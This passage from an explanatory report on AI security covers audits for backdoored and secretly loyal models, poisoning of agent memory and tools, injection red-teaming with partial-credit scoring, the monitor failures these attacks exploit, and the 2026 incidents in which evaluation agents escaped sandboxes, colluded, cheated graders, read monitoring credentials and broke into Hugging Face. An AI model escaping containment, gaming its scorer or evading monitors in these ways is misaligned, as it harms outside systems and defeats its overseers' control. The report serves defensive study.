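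| Ready-made transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| An internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best setups, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the auditor had to write them itself, the same techniques did no better than plain chat, partly because the auditor rarely used them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model being audited continue raw text, the auditor never used that option.

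Tools that read or change a model's internal computations helped only with some models. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The honesty adjustment often caused models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then wasted time investigating.

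Success also depended heavily on the behaviour. The first two rows below cover all four versions of each model, while the last two cover only versions with the weaker training against confessing.

| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | With an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 with Petri's transcripts |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri's transcripts |
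| Criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 with varied texts to continue |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Rarely found | 14 or 15 of 16 when the model writes the user's messages |

The last behaviour works like a backdoor because it appears only with certain users. The auditor found it when the model was asked to write a user's message and produced messages from made-up users who said they worked at Anthropic. As with Microsoft's scanner, the model's output revealed part of what it had learned in training.

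The auditor's success also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Some models learned from documents describing the behaviour, and others from example conversations. Across all tools, the auditor averaged 51.3% on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which combination best resembles a real hidden flaw, so neither average predicts how an audit of a frontier model would go. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a current auditor would probably do better.

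### Auditors that suspect every model

All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) suggests that false accusations can be a serious problem. It studied a model that inserts security flaws into code when it infers that it is working alongside other agents. An AI auditor read 36 of the model's outputs and reported a hidden policy in all ten runs, but it also reported a hidden policy in nine of ten runs on a clean model.

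The auditor's yes-or-no verdict was therefore almost worthless, but its account of what triggered the behaviour did distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one. The paper recommends giving a model the same task in different situations, such as alone and in a team, and comparing the results. It presents this only as a proof of concept, since it tested just those two models.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and raised no false alarms on the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate.

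A narrow and well-hidden behaviour is much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger used five fixed questioning techniques to audit their models with the secret loyalty. The auditor found nothing with any of them when it knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or even when it also knew which kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, success rates on the three main models ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model.

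They also used Petri, an open-source agent from Anthropic that simulates realistic situations, adjusts them to the target model's responses and picks out the most interesting transcripts. Petri could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until they gave it both the politician and the kind of user. With that information, 40% to 50% of its runs on the main models brought out the loyal behaviour. But 70% of its runs on the smallest untrained model also produced answers that looked loyal, so an auditor needs to compare a suspect model with a clean one. An auditor with a list of plausible politicians and user types could test every combination, but there would quickly be too many to be practical.

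Each test on the loyal models used only 20 or 30 samples, and the models were small, but the comparison with data monitoring is still informative. An old, inexpensive model found some of the poison by reading a hundred training conversations, while audits of the finished model mostly failed unless the auditor already knew much of what they were looking for. A developer who controls the training data therefore has a large advantage in finding this kind of hidden behaviour over a customer who doesn't.

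### Poison added after release

An attacker can also poison things an agent uses after its release, such as its memory, the documents it retrieves, the descriptions of its tools, or downloadable skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. These attacks don't change the model's weights, so a weight scanner won't detect them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that a probe developed on backdoored weights may not respond to an implant in the agent's context.

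Skills and tool descriptions are probably the easiest to check, because an operator can inspect them before installing them and again whenever they change. Memory is harder to check because the agent keeps rewriting it, so a scan would have to run each time the agent saves something. Retrieved documents can come in large numbers from many authors, which again raises the problem of false alarms. A scan for hidden instructions could also miss a document that contains no instructions but gives the wrong bank account number.

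A monitor is more likely to catch poisoning than to catch insecure code if the poison leads the agent to do something the user didn't request. But if the poison is in a memory entry saved weeks earlier, a reviewer who looks only at the current session could miss the entry and leave it in place.

### Results by type of hidden behaviour

Results so far are uneven for hidden behaviour that a model acquires in training. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested.

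| Hidden behaviour | Reading the training data | Scanning the weights | Questioning the model | Monitoring live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase | — | Found in 41 of 47 models | — | Probes reached an AUROC above 0.99 in controlled tests |
| Backdoor triggered by a topic or situation | — | The scanner's first step produced one related text in 512 | One auditor suspected a clean model almost as often as a backdoored one | — |
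| Secret loyalty to a politician | Found some poison, with two false alarms per 100 conversations | — | Fixed questions found nothing unless the auditor knew the politician | — |
| Hidden habits and biases in AuditBench | — | — | Found in 35.5% of runs with chat and 58.0% with the best added tool | — |
| Trait passed on through unrelated data | Individual examples contain no sign of the trait | — | — | — |

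## How testing and monitoring are combined in practice

No single method finds every kind of failure, so the largest developers run testing and monitoring together and use the results of each to improve the other. The combination works best against attacks that are already documented. It gives much less protection if testing and monitoring both miss the same kind of attack, or if a failure happens somewhere the monitor doesn't cover. Incomplete coverage and slow responses both contributed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

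### From a successful attack to a repair

The basic loop has four steps:

1. A red-teamer finds an attack that works and saves it with a record of what the agent did.
2. The developer trains the agent on that attack and others like it.
3. The developer replays the record to the monitor. If the monitor would have let the harmful action through, it needs new instructions or more training.
4. After release, alarms and incidents from real use supply new scenarios, which the red-teamer varies.

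OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser agent, described in December 2025, is an early public example of combining testing and monitoring. The automated attacker could try a draft injection in a simulator, which returned the agent's reasoning and actions, before settling on a final version. OpenAI retrained the agent against attacks such as the resignation email. It also used the attack records to look for weaknesses outside the model, including in its monitoring, and said it could feed techniques used by real attackers into the same loop of testing and fixes. The resignation email shows how the loop can deal with one class of attack, but not how much safer the agent became overall.

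Developers have published less about the third step. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's monitors by hand and with automated methods, and found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI used these jailbreaks to strengthen the monitors and to measure the improvement. This is a sensible way to fix a known weakness, but a monitor tuned and scored on the same attacks will probably do worse on new ones. The institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in the product or in how OpenAI enforced its policies.

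### Attack records as run-time checks

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, built a red-teamer and a monitor from the same material. Their red-teamer, TrajRed, gives an injection partial credit for how far it leads the agent towards the attacker's goal. For each goal, the researchers write down a sequence of K tool calls that would achieve it. If the agent makes the first M of them in order, the injection scores

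R = M / K

In one banking task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill containing text that tells the agent to look up scheduled payments and then make two transfers to the attacker. The injection asks for three actions, so K is 3. If the agent looks up the payments and then stops, the injection scores 1/3. If only complete success counted, it would score zero, the same as an injection the agent ignored. Partial credit therefore lets an attacker learn even if none of its injections fully succeeds.

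For each practice case, a language model wrote ten versions of each of several known attack templates. Zhu and Yang ran them all and compared versions of the same template, which produced 16,143 pairs of a better and a worse attack. They trained the attacker to prefer the better one, giving more weight to pairs whose scores differed more.

On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, TrajRed's attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the strongest earlier automatic method. The test had only 16 Slack cases, so the difference is about three cases. The main experiments targeted a small open model, Qwen3-4B.

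The monitor, TrajGuard, keeps a memory of the attacks that led the agent furthest. A language model receives this memory as background and scores the risk of each tool output before the agent reads it, and of each action before it runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above a set threshold ends the run, while a moderately high score is only logged. The monitor may also recognise a new attack that resembles an old one, because the memory isn't just a list of banned phrases.

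With TrajGuard on, TrajRed's attack success rate fell to 0.0%, and the success rates of the other attacks in the comparison fell to near zero. Zhu and Yang report that the agent kept its ability to complete harmless tasks.

This is good evidence that red-teaming records can make a monitor better at stopping similar attacks. It is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt, because TrajRed learned its attacks on the agent without TrajGuard. TrajGuard's memory also came from TrajRed's own attacks, so it was tested against the attacker it had the most information about, although the test cases were new. TrajGuard also reads the untrusted text, so an attacker could write an injection aimed at both the agent and the monitor. Anthropic hides tool outputs from auto mode's classifier to avoid this.

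### What a second layer adds

Suppose that 4% of attempts hijack an agent, and a monitor blocks 90% of those before they do harm. An attempt then succeeds 0.4% of the time. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^100 ≈ 33%

Without the monitor, it would be 98%. The result depends heavily on how many hijacks the monitor blocks:

| Share of hijacks the monitor blocks | Success per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
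|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 98% |
| 50% | 2% | 87% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 33% |
| 99% | 0.04% | 4% |

A monitor that stops half of all hijacks barely slows a persistent attacker, and one that stops 90% still lets one in three persistent attackers through.

These figures assume that nobody responds to the alarms. If the operator shuts the attacker out after the first blocked hijack, the attacker wins only if the monitor misses the first hijack, which has a 10% chance of happening however many attempts the attacker plans. If the operator waits for three blocked hijacks, the attacker's chance of winning rises to 27%. A quick response can therefore help as much as a considerably better monitor, provided that the operator can tell who is attacking. Operators can often identify a logged-in customer, but identifying the attacker is hard when the injections arrive on web pages or from new email addresses.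 Operators also can't shut out everyone who sets off an alarm if most alarms are false.

### When one attack beats both layers

The calculation also assumes that the monitor blocks 90% of whatever hijacks the agent. In general,

P(success) = P(agent follows the attack) × P(monitor misses it, given that the agent follows it)

The second probability can be much higher than the monitor's ordinary miss rate, because attacks that succeed against the agent may also be more likely than average to evade the monitor.

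For example, suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and each hijacks the agent in 4% of attempts. The monitor blocks every hijack from nine kinds and none from the tenth. In a test with equal numbers of each kind, it blocks 90% of hijacks, and an attacker who chooses at random has the same 33% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But the monitor gives no protection against an attacker who uses only the tenth kind, whose chance over 100 attempts is 98%. An adaptive attacker would probably discover the tenth kind fairly soon, because no other kind ever works.

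Direct measurements of shared failures are scarce, but Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers contains one. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). If the testers' failures had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Some commands presumably looked harmless to both people and the classifier.

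The same effect may partly explain why Codex's Auto-review blocked a smaller share of injections in Trajectory Labs' test than in OpenAI's own, although the tests also differed in other ways.

The loop between testing and monitoring can make the agent and the monitor fail on the same attacks. If both learn from one red-teamer's attacks, neither learns about attacks that the red-teamer never tries. Using the same underlying model for both has a similar risk. One remedy is to keep some attackers' attacks out of both layers' training, then test those attackers against the whole system and report how often they beat both layers. Another is to combine layers that work in different ways, such as a monitor and a fixed list of addresses the agent can email.

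### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The internal research model was responsible for much of this activity.

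Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. No outsider had told the agents to attack anyone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier. The dates below come from Constantin and from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a timeline compiled from an OpenAI conference talk.

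| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed models reaching the internet from their sandbox | The work continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| July 4 | The agents' activity caused an internal service to fail | OpenAI revoked credentials and fixed the weakness it had found |
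| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by AI agents | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |
| July 19 | OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems | It investigated and began revoking credentials |
| July 20 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials | Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised that its agents were the attackers |

Hugging Face's security team and AI agents stopped the activity on its systems. OpenAI (2026) says that its own security team also discovered suspicious activity internally, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage when the two companies shared their findings. Hugging Face therefore had a working defence before OpenAI, which was running the attacking agents, understood what they were doing.

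### What OpenAI wasn't monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring focused on models its staff were using and on the reinforcement learning of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor all other runs in which models used tools. For the cyberattack evaluation, it had also switched off the classifiers that normally stop a model from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full ability.

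According to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't given the evaluation the same safeguards as its released models, and said that monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably have exposed them sooner. This is plausible, because a monitor that read the agents' reasoning and messages would have had a lot to flag. METR found more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another, and quotes reasoning in which agents considered joining the attack.

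Better coverage would not have been enough. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. People had noticed models reaching the internet in May, and a tool had raised an alert in June. Another monitor might only have produced another alert for the same staff to dismiss. OpenAI needed a rule to stop by default after an alert until somebody had shown that it was harmless, and it adopted one in August for its most serious alerts.

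A break-in that defeats the sandbox can also put the monitor at risk. Constantin reports that while inside OpenAI's systems, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. One security lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

The incident also weakens the usual argument that failures during testing are harmless. That argument still holds when a red-teamer tries to make an agent send an email inside a simulation, but not when the agent can break out of the simulation and attack real systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic also discovered evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents in a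 cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before resuming most of its evaluation work around October 1.

### Changes after July, and a second escape

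Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The new network controls are supposed to ensure that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring and, since August 7, has required it whenever Astra, a more capable model then in development, uses tools.

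The incident also changed how OpenAI trains its models. Its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that some tasks in the evaluation were so hard that the agents concluded they might be impossible, which appears to have led them to cheat. OpenAI now makes more use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. It also wants agents to ask for help or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. This is the fourth step of the loop, in which a failure outside the test is used to improve training.

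On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training task got around the internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that.

Detection had improved since the spring, when the warning signs continued for weeks, but stopping the agent was still slow. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

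OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 to find the cause, and added blocks at two independent layers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company also used its strongest models to red-team the isolation around its training environment. The models found weaknesses, and OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences. It continues to run such tests, with several models working together to find a way out of the environment.

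Here the attacker tests the limits around an agent, whereas in the red-teaming of Atlas the attacker tried to fool the agent itself. A later model may find a gap that today's models miss, which is a good reason to keep monitoring an environment after it has passed.

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. It cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order from a person or an automatic rule. One such rule now stops work if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Control Room works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so each researcher's program doesn't need its own stop function. For research on frontier models, output also stops without an order if Control Room becomes unavailable.

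### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's development and use into three stages. OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
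| Internal deployment | In employees' everyday work | Training for safe behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | With outside customers | Training for safe behaviour, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. The models may not have finished their safety training, and they perform huge numbers of actions that nobody reads individually. Researchers also use larger groups of agents than ordinary customers do, including one group of 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Isolation is therefore the main protection, and monitoring has to detect when isolation fails.

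Internal deployment removes much of that isolation. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions, and replays records of real Codex work to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI continues to monitor everything the model does, especially any transfer of data out of the company. Employees who use Codex must normally keep Auto-review on.

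Before a public release, OpenAI runs its automated attackers again and reviews the alerts from internal deployment for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse across several accounts, which can expose an attack that looks harmless in any one session.

The replayed Codex sessions and the reviewed alerts are the most useful links between monitoring and testing in this arrangement. They let OpenAI test a new model on situations that really occurred, including ones no red-teamer had thought of. But replaying old sessions can't show what a new model will do with tools or permissions that didn't exist at the time.

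During training and before release, OpenAI also assesses how easy each model is to monitor, for example by checking whether it writes down an intention to cheat.

Almost all of this information comes from OpenAI itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a complete, evidence-based argument for safety as a long-term goal, so the documents will fall short of that standard at first. In November, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, started assessing OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

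### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft document

The other large developers also combine methods, but they have published different parts of the loop.

Anthropic has published the most detail about monitoring customers' agents. It turned overeager actions from real sessions into tests for auto mode's classifier. After Apollo Research's attacks, it improved the classifier without changing the agent. After its February exercise with stolen login details, it concluded that the agent's environment needed limits instead.

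Google DeepMind has published more about the first two steps of the loop, in which it continuously attacks Gemini and trains later versions on the successful attacks. It gives less evidence about the third step, because a lower attack success rate against the model doesn't show whether a monitor would catch the remaining attacks.

Microsoft sells part of the loop to companies that build their own agents. Microsoft (2025) introduced new tests for its AI Red Teaming Agent, which applies more than 20 attack strategies from the PyRIT toolkit. Customers can run it without writing code, or schedule it to test an agent each time they change the software. It has four tests designed for agents:

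- The data leakage test gives the agent simulated tools with invented sensitive data, then tries to make it reveal the data.
- The prohibited actions test checks whether the agent breaks the customer's own rules, such as one that requires a person to approve payments. Microsoft's tool drafts the list of rules, and a person must confirm it.
- The task adherence test checks whether the agent reached the user's goal, followed the rules and used the permitted steps.
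- The indirect injection test hides attacks in simulated emails and documents.

The task adherence test is a useful addition because it can find an agent that goes beyond its task even when no attacker is involved. Simulated tools keep failures away from real data, but the tests may then miss a weakness in the customer's actual permissions, such as an account with more access than its owner realised. The leakage test counts anything that looks like sensitive data, even if the agent made it up, so someone has to check which findings are real leaks.

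| Developer | Source of attacks | Use of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated red-teamers, outside testers and its own incidents | Trains agents, improves monitors and strengthens isolation |
| Anthropic | Real sessions, staff exercises and outside testers | Improves the monitor and limits the agent's environment |
| Google DeepMind | Automated adaptive attacks | Trains later Gemini models |
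| Microsoft | Automated attacks on customers' agents | Gives customers results to act on |

The table covers only what these companies have documented, and each may do more in private. It also can't be used to judge whose agents are safest. OpenAI has described the most complete loop, partly because it had to explain what went wrong in its own incidents. A company buying an agent would learn more from knowing how often an adaptive attacker gets past the model, the monitor and the permissions together, and how quickly someone stops the attack. None of the four has published these measurements for the full set of safeguards around a customer's agent.

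## Does automating both sides favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers can use a language model to write injections, test them and revise the ones that fail, just as a developer's red-teamer does. So far, the best evidence favours defenders, because a single attempt against the newest models is much less likely to succeed than it was in 2024. But nobody has published how the cost of a working attack has changed over the same period, and in conventional software, flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed.

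### The attacker's case

Attackers have the advantage of moving second, so they can choose a method to suit the defence a developer has released. This is how Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they tested. An attacker also needs only one attempt to succeed. Automation strengthens both advantages by reducing the effort needed to study a defence and to keep trying.

Attackers can also work in private. They can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider can refuse a request or close the account. They can also subscribe to the product they want to attack and practise on their own copy, where no victim would report the attempts.

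Private practice is of limited use to attackers, because attacks developed on a weak model often fail on a strong one. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, none of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. To beat a strong hosted model, an attacker usually has to practise on that model, and its developer can record the attempts.

### The defender's case

A developer can use the model's weights to measure how close an attack came to working, while an outsider sees only the model's reply. The developer also has the logs of everyone who uses the hosted model. Few attackers could match the computing power OpenAI spent on GPT-Red. When the developer retrains the model and replaces it on its servers, every customer gets the fix at once.

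Most defenders don't have these advantages, though, because they aren't the developer of a hosted model. A company that rents a model can't retrain it, and a copy of an open-weight model downloaded last year is still as vulnerable as it was then. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar argument about organisations with outdated security. Investment by large technology companies partly protects their customers, but many customers also run their own software, which they have to secure themselves. With agents, every customer gets the improved model, but an agent whose account has too much access keeps that access until the customer reduces it.

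A lead in computing power may also stop mattering. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that extra computing adds little once performance approaches a ceiling. If a small model can already write injections about as well as anyone can, a developer's larger attacker model will find few that the small one would miss. GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 on harder scenarios suggests that attackers haven't reached that ceiling yet.

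### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In the two cases they modelled, ground invasions and software attacks, these increases favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

They compare this to a country building a wall along its border. If the wall covers only half the border, an invader can concentrate on the gap, so a wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful.

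The software model concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can exceed N. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. Here is what happens when both sides find equally many:

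| Flaws found by each side | Known only to the attacker, if the system has 100 flaws | Known only to the attacker, if it has 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 89 |
| 100 | 0 | 99 |

With 100 flaws, the attacker does best when each side has found half of them. Beyond that point, more effort on both sides helps the defender. With 10,000 flaws, the same effort barely helps the defender, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw.

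The model assumes that no new flaws appear, that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that if the last assumption is dropped and both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender gains, because it will already know about more of the flaws the attacker finds. They thought highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. They called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but expected defenders to win in the long run if their tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

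### Phrasings and kinds of attack

An agent reads ordinary language, so an attacker can word the same instruction in more ways than anyone could list. If every wording is a separate flaw, the number of flaws, N, is practically infinite, and a defender who fixes them one at a time achieves almost nothing.

But a repair can affect more than one wording. If each repair also stopped 99 similar wordings, 10,000 wordings would behave like the 100 flaws in the table. So which side gains depends largely on how many wordings each repair stops.

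Training a model to resist known attacks also helps it resist many new ones, but not all. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every set that OpenAI had kept out of its training. For some detectors, protection against known attacks barely extends to new ones. In AutoDojo's tests, for example, PIGuard blocked every standard injection but missed many reworded ones.

Successful attacks kept accumulating at a steady pace in the contest, which is good evidence that successful wordings are plentiful. It is only weak evidence of many different kinds of attack, or of an endless supply of flaws, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates before counting. A participant could score again by changing a few words of a successful attack, and the contest didn't include any repairs that would have stopped the old attack from working.

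There are fewer kinds of attack than ways to word them, and AutoPI's catalogue contains only 34 techniques. But the catalogue lists only techniques people had already thought of, and new ones still appear, such as the fake chain-of-thought that emerged during OpenAI's self-play. Each new tool an agent can use also gives an attacker another place to plant text.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument also assumes that a fully defended point is almost impossible to break, which is why their defender eventually wins. But training a model makes a known attack less likely to work and rarely rules it out. Even a stock prompt injection occasionally worked against Claude Haiku 5.5.

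Neither assumption fits the evidence exactly. Agents seem vulnerable to a large, slowly growing number of attack types, and each repair weakens many related attacks without eliminating them. If so, developers can greatly reduce the attack success rate, but more effort alone probably won't bring it to zero.

### Attack success across model generations

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that prompt injection succeeded less often over time as training methods improved. The 2026 edition charts success rates for models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The security company Aikido summarises that evidence as showing that the success rate is falling but still relatively high, and that attacks on many major 2025 models succeeded after relatively few attempts.

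Attacks have continued to succeed less often against newer models in tests that treat successive models the same way. GPT-Red succeeded less often against each successive OpenAI release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, and Gray Swan's attackers succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8.

Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios for each round of their contest, so that the test doesn't go out of date. A lower attack success rate in a later round could therefore come from better models, harder scenarios or a change in who took part, since a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results.

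### What one working attack costs

A falling success rate makes attacks more expensive only if the price of each attempt doesn't fall faster. On average,

cost of one working attack = cost per attempt / success rate per attempt

In the contest, participants needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5, and an average of 31 across all 13 models. The $40,000 in prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the many hours that participants spent without winning anything.

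Gray Swan's later results allow a rough comparison between two model generations. Within 15 attempts per case, attackers succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. That is at most about 270 attempts per success against Opus 4.8 and 750 against Opus 5, nearly three times as many.

However, each attempt may be getting cheaper. If the price of running an attacking model fell to a tenth while the target took three times as many attempts to break, a successful attack would cost 30% as much as before. No published series tracks both changes. Money was evidently a small obstacle to attacking the models of 2025, since PIMiner's practice queries to four targets cost about $20 in total.

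Besides spending money, attackers also risk being noticed. Hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's agent give its operator many chances to notice, while the same attempts on the attacker's own account carry less risk. A useful estimate of attack cost would need to specify which of these two situations it covers.

### The model and the system around it

Successful attacks can increase even as models become more robust, because their expected number is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. If the success rate fell to a tenth of its previous level while agents met twenty times as many injections, successful attacks would double. The damage from each one would also grow if people trusted the more robust model with more access.

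A model that resists attacks in one test may still be vulnerable inside a product. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's attacks, but almost a fifth of Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access. Because the two tests used different attacks, they don't show whether Codex makes the model more or less vulnerable.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model fits fixed limits better than it fits training. An agent can reach only a limited number of tools, accounts and web addresses, and an operator can list and check them all, so complete coverage is a realistic goal for this part of the system. A blocked address also stays blocked however the attacker words the injection. But incomplete coverage gives little protection. In Google's Antigravity, one bad entry on the approved list was enough to let data out.

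Automation therefore probably helps defenders most when a recent hosted model runs with narrow permissions, and attackers most when an old model runs with broad ones.

### Software flaws as a comparison

Automated search has also changed conventional software security, which has much better records. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A separate count found 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

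VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that are exploited at about 1.4%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that the company divides the number of flaws newly found to be under attack in a period by the number newly recorded in that period. The two groups differ. Some of the flaws under attack are years old, and attackers may yet exploit many of the newly recorded ones.

The share was 2.7% in the second half of 2023. It has fallen because the number of recorded flaws has grown faster than the number exploited. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, to 495, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

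Garrity nevertheless thinks better models currently help defenders more. Of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. AI-found flaws therefore don't seem unusually dangerous, and finding each one gives defenders a chance to fix it before attackers exploit it.

Google researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attribute the increase mainly to attackers exploiting flaws that already had a patch, and think AI may be helping attackers work out the flaw from its patch. Publishing a patch can therefore help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it.

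### Finding faster than fixing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models so that they can find and repair software flaws. The company also reports flaws to open-source projects and tracks them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, on 2 November 2026, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the projects' maintainers.

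The dashboard from Anthropic (2026) counts more patched flaws, 629, because it includes fixes that maintainers released without answering the report. That is still only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported. The share of real flaws patched is probably somewhat higher, since Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those won't describe real flaws.

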